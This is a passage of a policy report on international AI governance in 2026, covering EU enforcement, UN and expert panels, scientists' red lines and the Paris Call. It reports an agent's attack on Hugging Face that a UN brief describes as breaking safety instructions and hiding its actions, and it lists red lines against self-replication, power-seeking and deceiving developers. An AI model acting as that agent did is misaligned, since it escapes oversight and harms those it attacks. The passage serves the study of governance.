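The Commission may have trouble proving a violation. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could still treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers have questioned whether the law covers this. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Hamish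 Hobbs, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told Soares for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that current safeguards were "entirely inadequate".

If the lawyers are right, the AI Act barely covers the models that worry many researchers most, those that companies use internally to speed up AI research. China's rules for services offered to the public have a similar gap. Even if the Commission won its case, AI development might not slow, because the company could pay the fine, improve its containment and train its next model on schedule.

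### Delays and Europe's limited reach

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. It did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which took effect a week later. But it is a warning for anyone relying on the Act, because EU governments and legislators delayed rules they had adopted only two years earlier.

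The EU gives up relatively little by adopting strict rules for frontier models, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. For the same reason, it cannot stop a training run in Texas and can only make safeguards a condition of selling the finished model to Europeans. A company that wants those customers may apply the safeguards everywhere, but it could also release the model late in Europe or keep it for its own use.

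Europe would give up more by restraining AI development if it built more frontier AI of its own, as some of its leaders hope. EU leaders held the bloc's first AI summit in Dublin in November, while a plan for very large computing centres was stalled. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they were briefed by Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral.

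### International bodies without a negotiation

The International AI Safety Report is the oldest of the international assessments. Governments commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Bengio leads about 100 experts who summarize the research on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to reduce them. They published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. About 30 countries nominate advisers who comment on the text, but the experts decide what it says. The report does not recommend policies.

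The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. Bengio co-chairs the panel. Its first brief, summarized in the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examined the attack on Hugging Face. The panel found three conditions for loss of control together in one real system: a goal its developers had not intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it. The most immediate lesson the panel drew was that OpenAI had neglected basic security. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel warned that stopping this attack did not show people could control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss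 of control.

The panel published the brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The brief criticises OpenAI and shows little sign of favouritism, but a government that dislikes the panel's findings can cite those ties as a reason to ignore the findings.

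The third body is a network of government AI testing institutes from nine countries and the EU, which began work in 2024. The institutes run joint tests and compare methods. China is not a member. In 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". By August 2026 the American centre had stopped publishing its safety reports on particular models.

The table compares these bodies with the EU's panel and with the panels that advise governments on the ozone layer.

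| Body | Mandate | Members | Government control | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Summarize the evidence | About 100 experts | Governments nominate advisers, experts control the text | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel | Summarize the evidence, without prescribing policy | 40 experts | General Assembly appoints them | Nobody, though a UN forum discusses the findings |
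| Network of testing institutes | Develop and compare tests | Government bodies | Complete | Nobody |
| EU scientific panel | Advise and warn the regulator | 60 experts | Commission appoints them | AI Office, within two weeks of an alert |
| Ozone panels | Assess the science, effects and substitutes | Hundreds of experts, some from industry | Governments set the questions but do not edit the advice | Treaty members, at least every four years |

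The ozone panels were effective largely because governments had already agreed on a limit that they could tighten on the panels' advice. No AI body advises governments that have agreed on a comparable limit for AI. The UN panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments exchange views but do not negotiate limits. In its statement to the first session, the EU asked for discussions based on a "credible, independent scientific baseline" (EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). A better baseline would help, but governments would still have no agreed limit to adjust in response.

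The EU panel comes closest to restraining state decisions, because the AI Office must answer its alerts. But it helps enforce an existing law in one market. It also lacks industry engineers like those who told the ozone panels which substitutes worked. Excluding AI companies' employees protects the panel's independence, but it makes the panel rely on what the companies disclose.

Bengio's many roles create another weakness. He helped write the EU code, leads one international assessment, co-chairs the other and sits on the EU panel. This lets him carry evidence quickly from one body to another, but when these bodies agree, governments have fewer independent opinions than they might seem to have. An attack on his credibility could also damage several of the bodies at once.

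### Meetings that scientists organize themselves

Bengio also helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers. Their most specific agreement came from a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where participants proposed five "red lines". They wanted no AI system to:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
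- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its developers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

In Venice that September, the group asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification. At its London meeting in April 2026, the group turned to more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks.

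Some of these concerns appeared in China's AI safety governance framework six months after the Beijing meeting. Xue Lan, the government adviser, had taken part in the meeting, so the concerns could plausibly have reached the government through him. But Chinese scientists could have raised the same concerns without the dialogues, and no government has made the red lines binding. The attack on Hugging Face came close to crossing the fourth red line, but fell short mainly because the damage was small.

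A different group met in Pacific Grove, California, on 8 and 9 April 2026 to discuss how AI could affect nuclear and biological weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies invited more than 100 people from universities, governments, American weapons laboratories and AI companies. It chose Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026), the organizers' account, argues that public debate concentrates on human extinction or on terrorists building a bomb, and neglects the dangers in between. For example, AI might help a technically advanced country overcome obstacles to building nuclear weapons, or convince a leader in a crisis that there is a brief chance to strike first.

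After the meeting, the organizers issued seven principles. Under three of them, people must keep meaningful control over the use of nuclear weapons, AI developers must help anticipate risks, and AI must not enable attacks on nuclear or biological facilities. The other four concern human survival, nonproliferation, responsible monitoring and the inclusion of all countries. The principles are much less specific than the laboratory rules from the 1975 meeting.

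Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and several states have endorsed the need for the process to continue. That is a smaller commitment than endorsing the principles. Diplomats reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that spring were less receptive. They removed all mention of AI from their draft and then failed to agree on a final document. The organizers of the 2026 meeting have no partner to enforce their conclusions, as the National Institutes of Health did for the biologists of 1975. They plan a second conference in April 2027 with the UN's disarmament research institute, which could bring them closer to diplomats. They cite Pugwash as a model, but its scientists could take their ideas to governments that were already negotiating a test ban.

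### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. EU law already requires OpenAI and Anthropic to report serious incidents to the AI Office, so the promised alerts would add most in countries without such a rule.

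On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. If they agreed, negotiators could need the UN panel's findings. The panel's September brief may have affected the timing of his appeal, but it did not give him the idea, because he had supported an international AI agency since 2023. He cannot start negotiations himself, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade the member states, including an American government that has rejected central international control of AI.
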